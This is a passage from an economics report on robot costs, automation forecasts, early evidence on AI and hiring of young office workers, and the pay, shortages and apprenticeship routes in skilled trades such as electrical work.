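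Breakdowns raise the cost because the owner pays for repairs and gets less work from the robot. If faults took up a tenth of the planned hours, the $20 in the top row would rise to about $22, not counting any repairs the maintenance contract didn't cover.

Leasing costs more than buying. Agility charges $8,500 a month to lease a Digit, plus $25,000 for deployment. Rojas (2026) calculates in *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor* that this comes to about $51 an hour on a single shift and $17 on two ten-hour shifts, six days a week. A leased Digit has to run for about 68 hours a week to cost less than the worker at $30.50 an hour, even if it works as fast. But a customer who leases has less to lose if a better robot appears in two years.

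A robot is less likely to save an employer money when it replaces a low-paid worker. The median hand packer earns $17.44 an hour. If benefits and payroll taxes add 30%, the packer costs the employer about $23 an hour, and a Digit that works as fast as the packer would have to run for about 71 hours a week to match that cost. Simpler machines can automate packing more cheaply, which is probably why Anthropic's study found that automating it was cost-competitive.

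Plumbers are better paid, so a robot would save more for each hour of plumbing it did. On the same assumption about benefits, a plumber costs about $40 an hour. But a robot plumber would have trouble working enough hours, because most households want repairs done in the daytime and the robot would spend part of each day in a van. If a robot with Digit's costs did only 1,000 hours of repairs a year, each hour would cost $80, twice as much as a plumber, even if the robot could do everything a plumber does at the same speed.

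Customers have not yet used these robots on a large scale. Agility's Digit robots have worked about 65,000 hours at customers' sites in nearly three years, roughly what 31 full-time employees would work in one year. The company's sales in 2025 were $1.78 million, and its operating loss was $140.2 million. Much of that loss may come from development spending, but today's prices still may not cover the full cost of supplying the robots.

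### Whether a 10% share is forty years away

Anthropic's study also estimates that robots will take 40 years to become cheaper than workers for 10% of job tasks if robot prices keep falling by about 3% a year, as they have in the past. According to 최, an immediate 20% price cut would raise the share of tasks where robots are cheaper only from 0.3% to 0.8%, so for most tasks robots are still far from costing less than workers.

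The 40 years depend heavily on the 3%:

share of today's cost remaining after *n* years = (1 − annual fall)ⁿ

If the cost of robot work falls by 3% a year, after 40 years it will be 0.97⁴⁰, or about 30%, of today's cost. The 10% share arrives at that cost level. If the cost fell by 15% a year instead, it would reach the same level in about seven and a half years. The table also shows when a robot would cost the same as a welder if it started at five times the welder's cost.

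| Annual fall in cost | Years to a 10% share | Years to match a welder |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 40 | 53 |
| 5% | 24 | 31 |
| 10% | 12 | 15 |
| 15% | 7.5 | 10 |

Extending a past trend is a reasonable way to forecast. According to Anthropic's earlier study of AI and the labour market, the US government's occupational forecasts have added little to simple extrapolation. But the trend in robot prices comes mostly from a period when robots repeated programmed movements, and the 2026 results suggest that both the machines and the way people set them up are changing.

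Cheap humanoids are the most obvious reason to expect costs to fall faster, and much of the pressure on prices comes from Chinese manufacturers. But the purchase price is only half of Digit's five-year cost, so even if the robot were free, the total would still be half of today's. If the purchase price fell by 15% a year and the other costs stayed the same, the total after seven and a half years would be about 65% of today's, far above the 30% needed.

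Speed matters more than the robot's price, because a robot that works twice as fast halves every cost per part, including maintenance and supervision. That saving equals 23 years of price falls at 3% a year, but a forecast based only on robot prices leaves it out. If Zhaofeng's humanoids match a skilled worker's speed within a year, as its chairman thinks they could, the cost per part will fall about as much in that year as it would in 30 years at 3% a year.

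A lower price and a higher speed together could make a robot cost less than a worker. Suppose a manufacturer sold a humanoid with Digit's abilities for $20,000 instead of $200,000 and doubled its speed. The five-year cost would fall from $400,000 to $220,000 and the robot would do twice as much, so the same work would cost about 28% of what it does today. Neither change has to take forty years, although the price cut would be steep for a machine built to work 20 hours a day.

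Easier programming would help most with short jobs. Digit's $20,000 deployment fee adds only $2 an hour if the robot does the same job for one shift a day over five years, but it would add $20 an hour if the job lasted six months. Many workshops and building sites offer only short jobs. If Claude can program industrial equipment as quickly as it programmed a robot dog for Ilie and colleagues, robots could become worthwhile for jobs that were previously too short to recover the cost of programming.

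The main reasons to expect a slower fall are poor reliability and the need for supervision. Epoch AI's review found in February 2026 that no method was reliable enough on the harder tasks for wide commercial use. General AI models have improved a great deal since then, but an employer would still have to pay somebody to watch for mistakes like those Bhamidipaty and colleagues found in simulation.

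Regulation could add a cost that robot manufacturers can't reduce. If the law required one electrician to be present for every robot doing electrical work, the employer would pay for both, and the robot would be worth buying only if it let the electrician finish much more work. If one electrician, costing about $40 an hour including benefits, could supervise four robots, supervision would cost $10 per robot-hour. Anthropic's study lists regulation, robots' abilities and people's preferences as barriers besides price, so employers would not necessarily choose a robot because it was cheaper.

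People have long made overoptimistic forecasts about robots, which is another reason for caution. In one example that Bhamidipaty and colleagues collected, a Wall Street analyst told *Time* in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away.

The study's calculation also assumes that wages and the content of jobs stay fixed, as 中村 points out. Rising wages would make robots competitive sooner. If pay grew by 1% a year while robot costs fell by 3%, the 10% share would be reached in about 30 years. If displaced office workers instead pushed warehouse pay down by 5%, robot prices would have to fall for nearly two more years to make up the difference. People who move into easy-to-enter jobs could therefore slightly delay the automation of those jobs by accepting lower pay.

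A more serious limitation is that the calculation holds each job's tasks fixed, while employers often automate by changing the work. The ratings allow for rearranged workplaces, since a task counts towards the 34% even if robots can do it only in a place designed for them. But the calculation misses changes that remove the hard part of a job. A welding firm could keep one person to position parts and climb ladders while several robots made the welds, instead of paying five times a welder's wage to automate everything. Bathroom pods reduce plumbing hours without requiring a robot that can do a plumber's job.

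If robots keep getting faster, 40 years looks too long for robot work to become cheap enough for a 10% share. Ten to twenty years seems at least as plausible. For it to happen in seven and a half years, supervision and upkeep would have to get cheaper almost as quickly as the hardware. The estimate is very uncertain because it relies heavily on AI ratings and one company's prices.

Even if a robot cost less than a worker, manufacturers would need time to build enough of them. To do ten percent of the work in the US, measured by working time, robots would have to replace about 15.5 million employees. If each robot worked as fast as a person for 80 hours a week, employers would need nearly eight million, about twice as many as all the conventional robots now in the world's factories. Agility plans to deploy about 800 of its new Digit robots in 2027. Figure and 1X each hope to make 100,000 robots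 a year within a few years. At that rate, one factory would take almost 80 years to build that many, and ten factories would take almost eight.

### How quickly robots learn to do new tasks

A falling price matters only for work that robots can do, so Anthropic's study also looked at how robots' abilities have grown over the past 50 years. Each year, robots became able to do about 2% of the physical work they previously could not do.

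Robots cannot yet do 26% of physical work. The 2% yearly reduction applies to the share that remains, so the gain shrinks as robots improve. At the past rate, that share would fall to about 21% in ten years and about 12% in forty. The table shows the chance that robots will become able to do a particular task they cannot do now, if every such task is equally likely to be next.

| Share of remaining tasks gained each year | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 40 years |
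|---|---|---|
| 2% (past rate) | 18% | 55% |
| 5% | 40% | 87% |
| 10% | 65% | 99% |

Even at the past rate, robots are slightly more likely than not to learn any given task during the career of a 20-year-old who plans to work until 60. The risk is much smaller for a 50-year-old plumber with ten or fifteen years left to work.

The rate will probably be higher in the coming decade than it was in the past. Playground's tests showed progress speeding up sharply between August and late November 2026. The tests used laboratory tasks, many chosen because researchers thought robots could soon do them, so robots are unlikely to improve as fast at repair work. Still, reaching 5% a year would require only a modest acceleration compared with the one in those tests.

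Some tasks are more likely to be automated next than others. Robots may learn to tighten a nut in plain view long before they can find a slow leak behind a bath. The study's total includes a task as soon as a robot can do it in a place designed for robots. A robot might be able to replace a valve on a factory bench in 2030 but still not in an old kitchen in 2040.

### What earlier robots did to pay and jobs

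Anthropic's study found that over the past 50 years, pay and employment fell more in jobs that were more exposed to robots than in other jobs. This is consistent with robots replacing workers, but it doesn't show that robots caused the whole difference. Many of the exposed jobs were in factories, where cheaper imports, companies moving production abroad and the decline of trade unions may also have reduced pay and employment.

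In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo tried to isolate the effect of robots by comparing local labour markets across the United States between 1990 and 2007. Some areas had many jobs in industries that were adopting robots quickly, such as carmaking, and others had few. The economists estimated that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. A 0.42% cut to today's median pay of $24.51 an hour would be about 10 cents an hour.

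Other research, including the German study by Dauth and colleagues, has found no overall loss of jobs. In *Robots at Work* (2018), Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. They found that robots raised productivity growth and lowered prices without significantly reducing total employment, although low-skilled workers did a smaller share of the work. Anthropic wrote in its earlier labour-market study that research on industrial robots and employment has reached "opposing conclusions".

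Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each study compares. When a car plant installs robots, its town may lose jobs and local shops may lose customers, so a comparison between towns shows a clear loss. But the cars also become cheaper, which leaves buyers all over the country with more to spend on other things. A comparison between towns can easily miss some of those gains because they are spread widely. A comparison between industries captures sales growth at firms that use robots, but it can miss the shops' lost business.

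Countries also differ in how employers treat workers whose tasks robots take over. Many German factory workers moved to new roles with the same employer. An American worker who had to look for a new job in a town with a shrinking factory would be more likely to end up unemployed or on lower pay. So the American and German results can both be right.

These studies agree more on who loses than on how many jobs disappear. The losers were mostly routine factory workers, low-skilled workers and, in Germany, young people who would otherwise have started in manufacturing. Packers and warehouse workers resemble these groups much more than plumbers do, since industrial robots were rarely used outside factories and had little direct effect on home repairs.

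## Hiring and pay in offices and trades since 2022

Economists have decades of records on how factory robots affected pay and jobs, but only about four years of records on AI that works with language, starting with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Since then, prospects in office work have worsened mainly for people looking for their first office job. Overall employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has kept growing, and pay in the best-known trades has risen more slowly than talk of a boom suggests.

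### Young workers in AI-exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by the task scores from *GPTs are GPTs* and divided them into fifths.

| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
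|---|---|
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth | +4% |
| All ages, all occupations | +6% |

Since 2022, employment of young workers has grown by 10% in the less exposed jobs and fallen by 11% in the exposed ones. The exposed jobs therefore have 19% fewer young workers than if they had grown at the same rate as the others, and this is the figure the researchers now emphasise. About half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. Those include most physical work, from cleaning to roofing, so the growth is weak evidence about the skilled trades.

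The same gap was 15% a year earlier. The headline figures in earlier versions of the study were 13% and 16%, but they came from a statistical model that adjusted for firm-wide changes, so comparing them with the 19% would exaggerate how fast the gap has grown.

The gap arose mostly because firms hired fewer young people, and there was no comparable gap among experienced workers in the same occupations. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks outright, while employment was flat or rising where people mainly use it as an aid. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, young workers also lost ground in occupations that depend on knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in those that depend on knowledge learned through practice. The kind of knowledge Polanyi described, which people have but cannot fully explain, may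 therefore still protect some lawyers, but it offers little protection to a new graduate whose knowledge comes mostly from books.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these patterns descriptive and do not claim that AI caused all of them. The gap shrinks when they allow for the education each occupation requires, and some of it opened before ChatGPT's release. It is also larger in the ADP data, which over-represent big firms and AI-exposed jobs, than in national surveys.

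### Other signs that beginners are struggling

In a March 2026 Anthropic study, Massenkoff and McCrory looked for the same effect in the government's monthly household survey, counting how many people aged 22 to 25 started a new job each month. About 2% a month started one in occupations with no observed AI use, and that rate held steady. The rate for the most exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point. Its average since ChatGPT's release was 14% lower than in 2022, a barely statistically significant difference. Workers over 25 showed no such fall.

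The same study found no clear rise in unemployment among exposed workers, although it could have detected a difference of about one percentage point. This may be because people who never get a first job often don't count as unemployed, for example if they go back to studying. The Dallas Fed found that employment of young people in exposed jobs fell mainly because fewer of them moved straight into work from outside the labour force, for example from college.

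A later paper, *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), does find that unemployment has risen more since late 2022 in occupations with greater AI exposure, especially among the young. Workers in those occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, but they are not losing jobs any faster.

In the Census Bureau paper *Graduating into Disruption*, Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) scored each college major by the AI exposure of the jobs its recent graduates had entered before language models spread. For new graduates in the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by five percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. This shift is a small version of the crowding that Autor worries about, in jobs that are easy to enter.

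### Studies that find little or no effect

The Budget Lab at Yale University's first study, which its co-authors described for Brookings in 2025, tracked how the mix of occupations changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. If AI were automating jobs at scale, a smaller share of people should work in the occupations most at risk, but the study found that this share was stable. An updated analysis on 14 October 2026 still found no clear link between AI and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

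A measure of the whole workforce can easily miss a change among beginners. Suppose 3% of all workers are aged 22 to 25 and in an exposed occupation. If that group were 19% smaller than it would otherwise have been, total employment would be only about 0.6% lower, or less than that because some of those people would have found other work.

Payroll totals by industry have the same weakness. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) found no decline linked to AI exposure up to the first quarter of 2026. The estimated difference between more and less exposed industries was 1.1 percentage points with a standard error of 1.9, so it could easily be due to chance. Payroll did fall in computer systems design, the industry most directly exposed to language models. According to the paper, payroll data at this stage would look the same whether AI was spreading slowly or having no effect.

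The findings of Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, are harder for the pessimists to explain because they cover the people most at risk. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 did not spike compared with earlier summers in June, July and August 2026, when the new class was looking for work. It also did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but did not change the conclusion.

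Fairlie and Wu's finding is compatible with the Census study, because a graduate who takes a job that does not require a degree, such as one in a café, still counts as employed. But EPI's *Class of 2026* reports that the share of recent graduates in such jobs has risen only slightly in three years and is still lower than in 2017.

Researchers disagree about pay as well. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, estimate that real wage growth fell by 6.7% in highly exposed occupations after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. In the payroll data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers adjusted hiring and left base pay alone. Edlich and Slok also estimate a fall of 24.3% for service workers, which seems too large for AI to have caused in two years. The payroll study is more convincing here because it follows individual workers' records month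 by month.

Together, these studies make it likely that offices have cut back on hiring beginners for exposed jobs. They do not show that experienced office workers have lost their jobs in large numbers.

### Interest rates and the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022

AI arrived at the same time as two other changes. Employers had hired heavily as the pandemic eased, and vacancies in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in the spring of 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, which made it more expensive for firms to expand.

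Both changes probably explain part of the early decline. They explain less well why the gap for young workers kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked. High rates also make mortgages more expensive and slow home-building, so they should have hurt many tradespeople as well as programmers. The gap persists when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms, which did much of the pandemic hiring.

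Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, studied in *Aggregate or Structural?* why people were leaving unemployment more slowly in March 2026 than in July 2023. Workers in occupations with low AI exposure accounted for about half of the slowdown. The rate of leaving unemployment fell most for strongly attached workers in highly exposed occupations, but exposed workers contributed at most about a third of the slowdown because there are fewer of them among the unemployed. The AI exposure scores were published in 2020, before language models were good at office work, so these shares are rough.

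The next year should help show whether a weak economy or AI is the main reason young office workers have fallen behind. Berger (2026), in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, saw mounting evidence that the general job market was recovering. If the weak economy was the main reason, young office workers should now begin to catch up, but if it was AI, the gap should stay open or widen.

### Are high-school graduates now finding work sooner?

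In October 2026 the journalist Annie Lowrey made the case for physical work in an *Atlantic* article, *Time to Consider Becoming a Bricklayer*. She wrote that demand for young pipe fitters and crane operators had soared, that early-career blue-collar workers in many regions were making six figures, and that high-school graduates were unemployed for shorter periods than college graduates for the first time in recent history. Alter (2026) quotes all three claims in *Should we tell our kids to become bricklayers?*

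The claim about jobless spells is correct but proves less than it seems to. The table uses figures for people aged 22 to 27 from the Cleveland Fed's *College Degrees and the Labor Market* (2026).

| | High-school graduates | College graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Average spell of unemployment, 1976–2000 | 11 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Average spell of unemployment, 2024–2025 | 11 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Share entering unemployment each month, 2024–2025 | 3.9% | 1.8% |

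College graduates have been finding work more slowly since around 2000, while high-school graduates find it no faster than they did in the last century. The two groups' job-finding rates had already converged by about 2018 or 2019, so AI cannot be the main cause, although it may have added to the trend recently.

High-school graduates also become unemployed about twice as often, so their unemployment rate remains higher even when their spells of unemployment are shorter. The difference in rates narrowed from about five percentage points to 2.5 by the summer of 2025. The group covers everyone whose education stopped at high school, including cashiers and packers, and few of them are pipe fitters.

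### Pay in the trades

Six-figure pay is uncommon in the trades. An electrician on the median wage earns about $63,000 a year for a 40-hour week. To earn $100,000, with overtime paid at one and a half times the normal rate, they would have to work about 56 hours a week all year. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, only about a tenth of electricians earned more than $106,000 in May 2024, and probably few of those were beginners.

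Growth in pay is a better test of a boom. The table compares median hourly pay in the Bureau's survey of employers.

| Occupation | May 2022 | May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrician | $28.96 | $30.38 | +4.9% |
| Plumber or pipefitter | $28.89 | $30.67 | +6.2% |
| Heating and cooling technician | $24.71 | $29.33 | +18.7% |
| All occupations | $22.26 | $24.51 | +10.1% |

Prices rose by about 10% over the same three years, so the median electrician and plumber could buy less in 2025 than in 2022, while the median heating technician could buy more. Pay for lower-skill work grew at least as fast as pay in the trades. Between May 2024 and May 2025, median pay rose by 2.5% for janitors and by 1.3% for both electricians and plumbers, though janitors still earn far less.

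The number of employed electricians rose from about 690,000 to 757,000, growing roughly twice as fast as total employment. Their pay still fell behind prices, most likely because enough new people were entering the trade to meet the demand.

The survey may miss some of the boom. It combines three years of employers' answers, so changes in pay show up slowly, and it leaves out overtime pay and the self-employed. An influx of new apprentices would also lower median pay, even if every experienced electrician got a rise. The survey's data end in May 2025, before much of the recent data-centre building. Vacancies may have risen since then. ZipRecruiter's undated *Unclogging the Pipeline* cites official figures showing a 34% rise in construction vacancies in a year.

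In May 2026, the White House's *Powering America's Future* went much further and asserted that median pay in the trades now matches or exceeds that of many four-year degrees. Whether this is true depends on which degrees and trades one picks. Smith, who has worked in the trades for more than 30 years, replies in *So You Think You Could Be An Electrician?* (2026) that college graduates still earn more on average, and that careful research attributes much of the difference to the degree itself. Lowrey agrees that college still greatly increases most students' earnings.

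### Where the shortage figures come from

The White House also reported that 94% of contractors face labour shortages. A contractor who reports a shortage may mean only that good workers won't accept the pay on offer. Most national figures, though they sound more exact, come from organisations with a reason to promote the trades or to sell something to people who promote them.

Area Development, a magazine for companies choosing where to build, worked with Lightcast, which sells labour-market data. Facilities Dive reported a separate Lightcast estimate in August 2026. The figure in Money Talks News' *There's Still a Heavy Demand for Workers. It's in Blue-Collar Jobs* (2026) comes from the Alliance for America's Skilled Trades. PHCPPros, a plumbing and heating magazine, published a figure from the campaign Bring Back the Trades and F.W. Webb, which sells plumbing and heating supplies. Trippie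 wrote *America Doesn't Have Enough Skilled Workers* (2026) for the America First Policy Institute, which supports President Trump's policies.

| Figure | Reported by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 million short each year | Area Development | 2.9 million openings minus 1.25 million people finishing training |
| 1.3 million short | Facilities Dive | 2.1 million openings a year, about three for each person finishing training |
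| 1.7 million needed each year to 2035 | Money Talks News | All the workers employers will need, including those they will find |
| 1.4 million jobs unfilled by 2030 | PHCPPros | Seven trades, which have 5.6 million jobs today |
| 7.3 million open positions by 2034 | Trippie | Openings across the trades over several years |

The figure 1.7 million is the gap between openings and trained people in one source, but total demand in the other. The training system would supply about half of that demand, so quoting the second source as showing "a shortage of 1.7 million" roughly doubles the gap.

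Subtracting training completions from openings also overstates the gap. Lightcast counts an occupation as a skilled trade if people can enter it through on-the-job training and experience, but many who do so never complete a formal programme. A roofer's helper who becomes a roofer and a welder who returns after five years in another job both fill openings without adding to completions, so the calculation treats those openings as unfilled.

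Taken literally, the results cannot hold for long. Lightcast's definition covers about 20 million jobs, so if employers failed to fill 1.3 million openings every year, nearly two-thirds of those jobs would be empty after ten years. In the seven trades, 1.4 million unfilled jobs would equal a quarter of all the jobs they have today. Employers facing a shortage that large would raise pay quickly, and electricians' pay would not have fallen behind inflation. Among the groups in the pay table, a shortage looks plausible only for heating technicians.

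### Retirements and immigration enforcement

Most openings in the trades replace someone who has left. SkillUp, which promotes career training, cites an official projection that employment of electricians will grow 9% between 2024 and 2034, with about 81,000 openings a year. In an occupation of about 820,000 people, that growth creates only about 7,400 new jobs a year, so about nine in ten openings come from people leaving the occupation.

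Retirement explains only some of this turnover. According to Lightcast, about five million workers in the skilled trades, a quarter of the total, are 55 or older. If all of them retired within ten years, they would create about 500,000 openings a year, roughly a quarter of the 2.1 million that Lightcast estimates. Many of the other openings must come from people who leave for different work, perhaps because of injuries, irregular hours or a better offer. Those departures make room for newcomers, but they may also be a sign of problems that newcomers would face.

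Immigration enforcement could also create openings. Immigrants make up roughly a quarter of US construction workers, and a larger share of drywall installers and roofers than of electricians. Removing them should raise pay most in trades that do not require a licence, the reverse of what happened on Norwegian building sites. But builders who cannot find framers would finish fewer houses and need fewer electricians, so the net effect on electricians could go either way.

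### The data-centre boom and what happens if it slows

Data centres are the newest source of demand and the one that Jensen Huang stresses. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimates that the United States will need 140,000 workers for AI data centres by 2030, including electricians, pipefitters, welders, equipment operators and labourers. To train enough of them, the number of apprenticeships would have to grow by half, according to CSIS's *Can the United States Meet Skilled Trade Labor Demand Through 2030?*

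That is a lot of work for a few occupations, but only about 1% of the 12.5 million jobs in the trades, broadly defined. The whole data-centre workforce in 2030 would be smaller than the 155,000 electricians, plumbers and heating technicians needed each year, so the numbers don't support Alter's claim that most of them are needed for data centres.

The building boom may not last as long as an apprenticeship. An electrician who starts training in 2027 would not qualify until after 2030, when the CSIS estimate ends. Politics could end the boom sooner in some places. Several states voted on moratoriums in the November 2026 midterm elections, and Texans elected a governor, Gina Hinojosa, who has promised to stop new data centres. Maintaining a finished data centre also takes far fewer electricians than building one.

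The formula from the worked example on crowding gives a rough estimate of the effect on pay. If all 140,000 jobs disappeared and the loss spread evenly across 12.5 million workers, demand would fall by 1.1% and, with the Norwegian elasticity of 1.5, pay would fall by about 0.7%. But the loss would not spread evenly. If half of those jobs belonged to electricians, demand for electricians would fall by about 9% and their pay by about 6%, or $1.90 an hour at the median.

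If the data-centre boom ended, electricians near the largest building sites would suffer most, especially any who had bought a house counting on overtime pay. Electricians who repair old wiring would be less affected, though they might have to compete for work with those who had left the sites. A wider construction slump would be much worse. Between 2007 and 2010, the country lost about two million construction jobs, and unemployment among construction workers passed 20%.

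## Moving from an office job to a trade

An office worker who retrains as an electrician first spends several years on an apprentice's pay, and later faces the risk of a slump in construction. Many people say they are considering such a move, but far fewer seem to have made it, and most of those who have are young.

### Who is moving

Researchers have little information on how many people have changed course because of AI, according to Yoder's *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs* (Hechinger Report, 2026). There is much better evidence that people are worried about AI's effect on jobs. In a Pew poll released in August 2026, 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, up from 61% two years earlier. In an ADP survey quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Job Forever* (2026), only 22% of people aged 27 to 39 who use AI several times a week thought their own jobs were safe.

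Surveys about the trades often count plans together with actual moves. KQED's *Gen Z Embraces Trades as the College-to-Career Pipeline Cracks* cites one in which more than a third of young graduates either worked in skilled blue-collar jobs or planned to. That figure counts graduates with only a vague plan to enter a trade the same as those already working in one.

Enrolment records are better evidence. Enrolment in mechanic and repair technician courses at two-year colleges grew 10.4% in autumn 2025, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *Preliminary Fall Report Shows Steady Undergraduate Enrollment Growth* (2025), though only half of institutions had reported by then. Growth at vocational colleges then slowed. According to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Final Spring Enrollment Trends* (2026), public two-year colleges with a vocational focus gained 24,000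 students (2.8%), while those whose students mostly go on to a four-year college gained 112,000 (5.5%).

Undergraduate enrolment in computer science fell by about 12% in autumn 2026, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). But enrolment in health courses grew by 6.2% at four-year colleges and 4.3% at two-year colleges, so some of the students leaving computer science may be choosing nursing rather than a trade. Total enrolment barely changed. According to Barshay's *Americans may have soured on college* (2026), Americans' opinion of college has worsened much more than their behaviour has changed.

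Apprenticeships have grown faster. The U.S. Department of Labor (2026) counted more than 480,000 construction apprentices in the 2025 fiscal year, up from about 308,000 in 2021. Yoder reports that the number of apprentices aged 24 or under in all fields rose 20% between 2022 and 2024. AI can explain only part of this, because the growth began long before ChatGPT. The number of active apprentices more than doubled between 2014 and 2024, to about 680,000, according to Community College Daily's *New stats on registered apprenticeships*. JFF's *Reaching the goal of one million apprenticeships* reports that the growth is now levelling off.

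The people in news stories about the trend have mixed motives. Keon Davis, whom Yoder interviewed, became a primary-school teacher, not a tradesman, after watching AI take over tasks from his marketing internship. Nizier Lawrence left college after three years, partly because he was homesick, and is training as an electrician in New York. In Scripps News' *Gen Z trades tech for tools*, Erika Miguel left a technology job for free upholstery training because she wanted more creative work. An apprentice in Marketplace's *AI is pushing young people toward the trades* (2025) had a university education but had not built a career from it. None of them is an experienced office worker who lost a job to AI, the kind of person the advice to "learn a trade" is usually meant to help.

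If such people applied in large numbers, apprenticeship places would soon run out. JFF puts the number of new apprentices at just over 300,000 a year across all occupations, so the 890,000 office workers in the earlier example of crowding would fill all of those places for about three years. The government's target has also become easier to meet. Bloomberg Government's *Labor Department Losing Ground on Key Trump Jobs Initiative* reports that President Trump called for a million new apprentices, but officials now describe the goal as a million active ones. It also reports that Congress has kept funding flat at $285 million.

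### What an apprenticeship costs

An apprentice pays little or nothing for training and earns a wage from the start, but the wage is low. The careers site ResumeGeni's guide *Electrician Salary* (2026) puts typical pay for first-year electrical apprentices at 40% to 50% of a qualified electrician's, rising to 75% to 85% by the fourth year. At 45% of the national median for electricians, a first-year apprentice would earn about $28,400. That estimate may be somewhat low, because official job categories count apprentices as electricians, and Bureau of Labor Statistics figures show that only a tenth of electricians earn less than $42,640.

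Of the roughly 167,000 people who started a registered apprenticeship in 2017, 46.8% had completed it six years later, according to Social Finance's *Reaching one million active apprentices starts with retention*. American Institutes for Research's *Improving Apprenticeship Completion Rates* quotes a lower Labor Department figure from 2021, of under 35%.

The completion rate for construction apprentices does not look much better. Independent Electrical Contractors' *Merit Shop Apprenticeship Growth Accelerates, but Construction Workforce Gap Persists* reports a contractors' association's estimate that the industry had 313,000 to 336,000 active apprentices in 2025 and 38,000 to 43,000 finished. If apprentice numbers were steady and everyone completed a four- or five-year programme, about 70,000 would finish each year. Recent growth explains some of the difference, because many apprentices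 have only just started.

Older starters may be more likely to finish than these averages suggest. In an Aspen Institute study of building trades, reported by the trade news site Construction Dive, apprentices who began between the ages of 25 and 34 finished more often than those who came straight from high school. But according to accounts in the same study, many apprentices could not pay their bills because work was irregular, and that problem is likely to be worse for a 45-year-old with a mortgage. *The Hazards of Training* found that construction apprentices in programmes run jointly by unions and employers were more likely to finish than similar apprentices in programmes run by employers alone. Women and members of ethnic minorities finished less often.

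A slump can also lengthen the training. According to ResumeGeni, most states require at least 8,000 hours of work before the licensing exam. An apprentice whose employer runs out of work stops logging hours, and *The Hazards of Training* found that apprenticeships take longer when unemployment is high.

US law bars apprenticeship programmes from rejecting applicants over 40 because of their age, but getting in can still be difficult. A speaker on the podcast The Lost Art Of the Skilled Trades described a relative in his mid-thirties, with a family and 15 years of corporate work, who tried and failed to get into a union electrical apprenticeship. Applicants can try again, but each attempt may take several months. An employer may also hesitate to spend four years training someone who will retire 16 years later, although a 20-year-old might leave for another firm sooner than that.

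### Injuries and wear on the body

The danger varies widely between trades. In the federal count of fatal work injuries for 2023, roofers died at a rate of about 52 per 100,000 full-time workers, compared with about 20 for structural ironworkers and 3.5 for all occupations. At the roofers' rate, someone who spent 20 years in the trade would have roughly a 1% chance of dying at work. Electricians die at work less often than roofers but more often than the average worker. Nonfatal injuries are much more common. Construction firms record about two injuries or illnesses a year for every 100 full-time workers, several times the rate in finance and insurance.

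An electrician's work is hard on the knees and back even without an injury. Electricians spend 89% of the workday on their feet, and nearly all have to kneel, crouch or work in other low postures, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Fewer than one in twenty can choose whether to sit or stand, and a fifth work in loud noise. They may also have to lift parts weighing up to 50 pounds. Someone who starts at 45 would have to keep doing this work until 65 to earn a full return on the training.

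### The case for staying in school

Smith, the long-serving tradesman who disputes that electricians now out-earn graduates, broke both heels in a construction accident at 20. When he was an apprentice, older workers used to show the young ones their hands and urge them to go back to school, and he thinks they were mostly right. According to research he cites, a degree is in many cases worth hundreds of thousands of dollars over a career. He also notes that students at public colleges in their own state paid an average of less than $2,500 a year in tuition and fees in 2024, after grants, while the popular story often assumes $200,000.

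Smith also thinks office workers misjudge blue-collar work because they look only at its best jobs. They know that a bank teller is not a partner at McKinsey, but they treat a well-paid union electrician as typical. The median blue-collar worker, he writes, is not in the trades and is more likely to deliver parcels for about $40,000 a year. The apprenticeship figures support his point, since many people who set out to become electricians will end up in some other job.

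The best reply is that Smith's evidence on pay comes from people who graduated before AI could do much office work. If AI permanently reduces what employers pay for knowledge learned from books, past returns to college will overstate future ones. Unemployment among new graduates had already reached 9.5% in September 2025, according to Fortune (2026). But a hard first year is a small part of a career, and Fortune adds that most data still show graduates doing better over a working life. The reply also does not address Smith's points about injury.

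Much of this dispute is irrelevant to an office worker who already has a degree. The tuition is spent, and the worker has to decide whether future earnings from the degree are worth more than a new trade.

### What retraining has achieved

Displaced workers can lose income for years, even after they find new jobs. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) followed experienced Pennsylvania workers who left struggling firms in the 1980s. Over the long term, they lost an average of about 25% of their earnings each year, partly because some of their skills were useful only to their old employers. Those workers came largely from industry, so the figure is only a rough guide to what a displaced accountant would lose.

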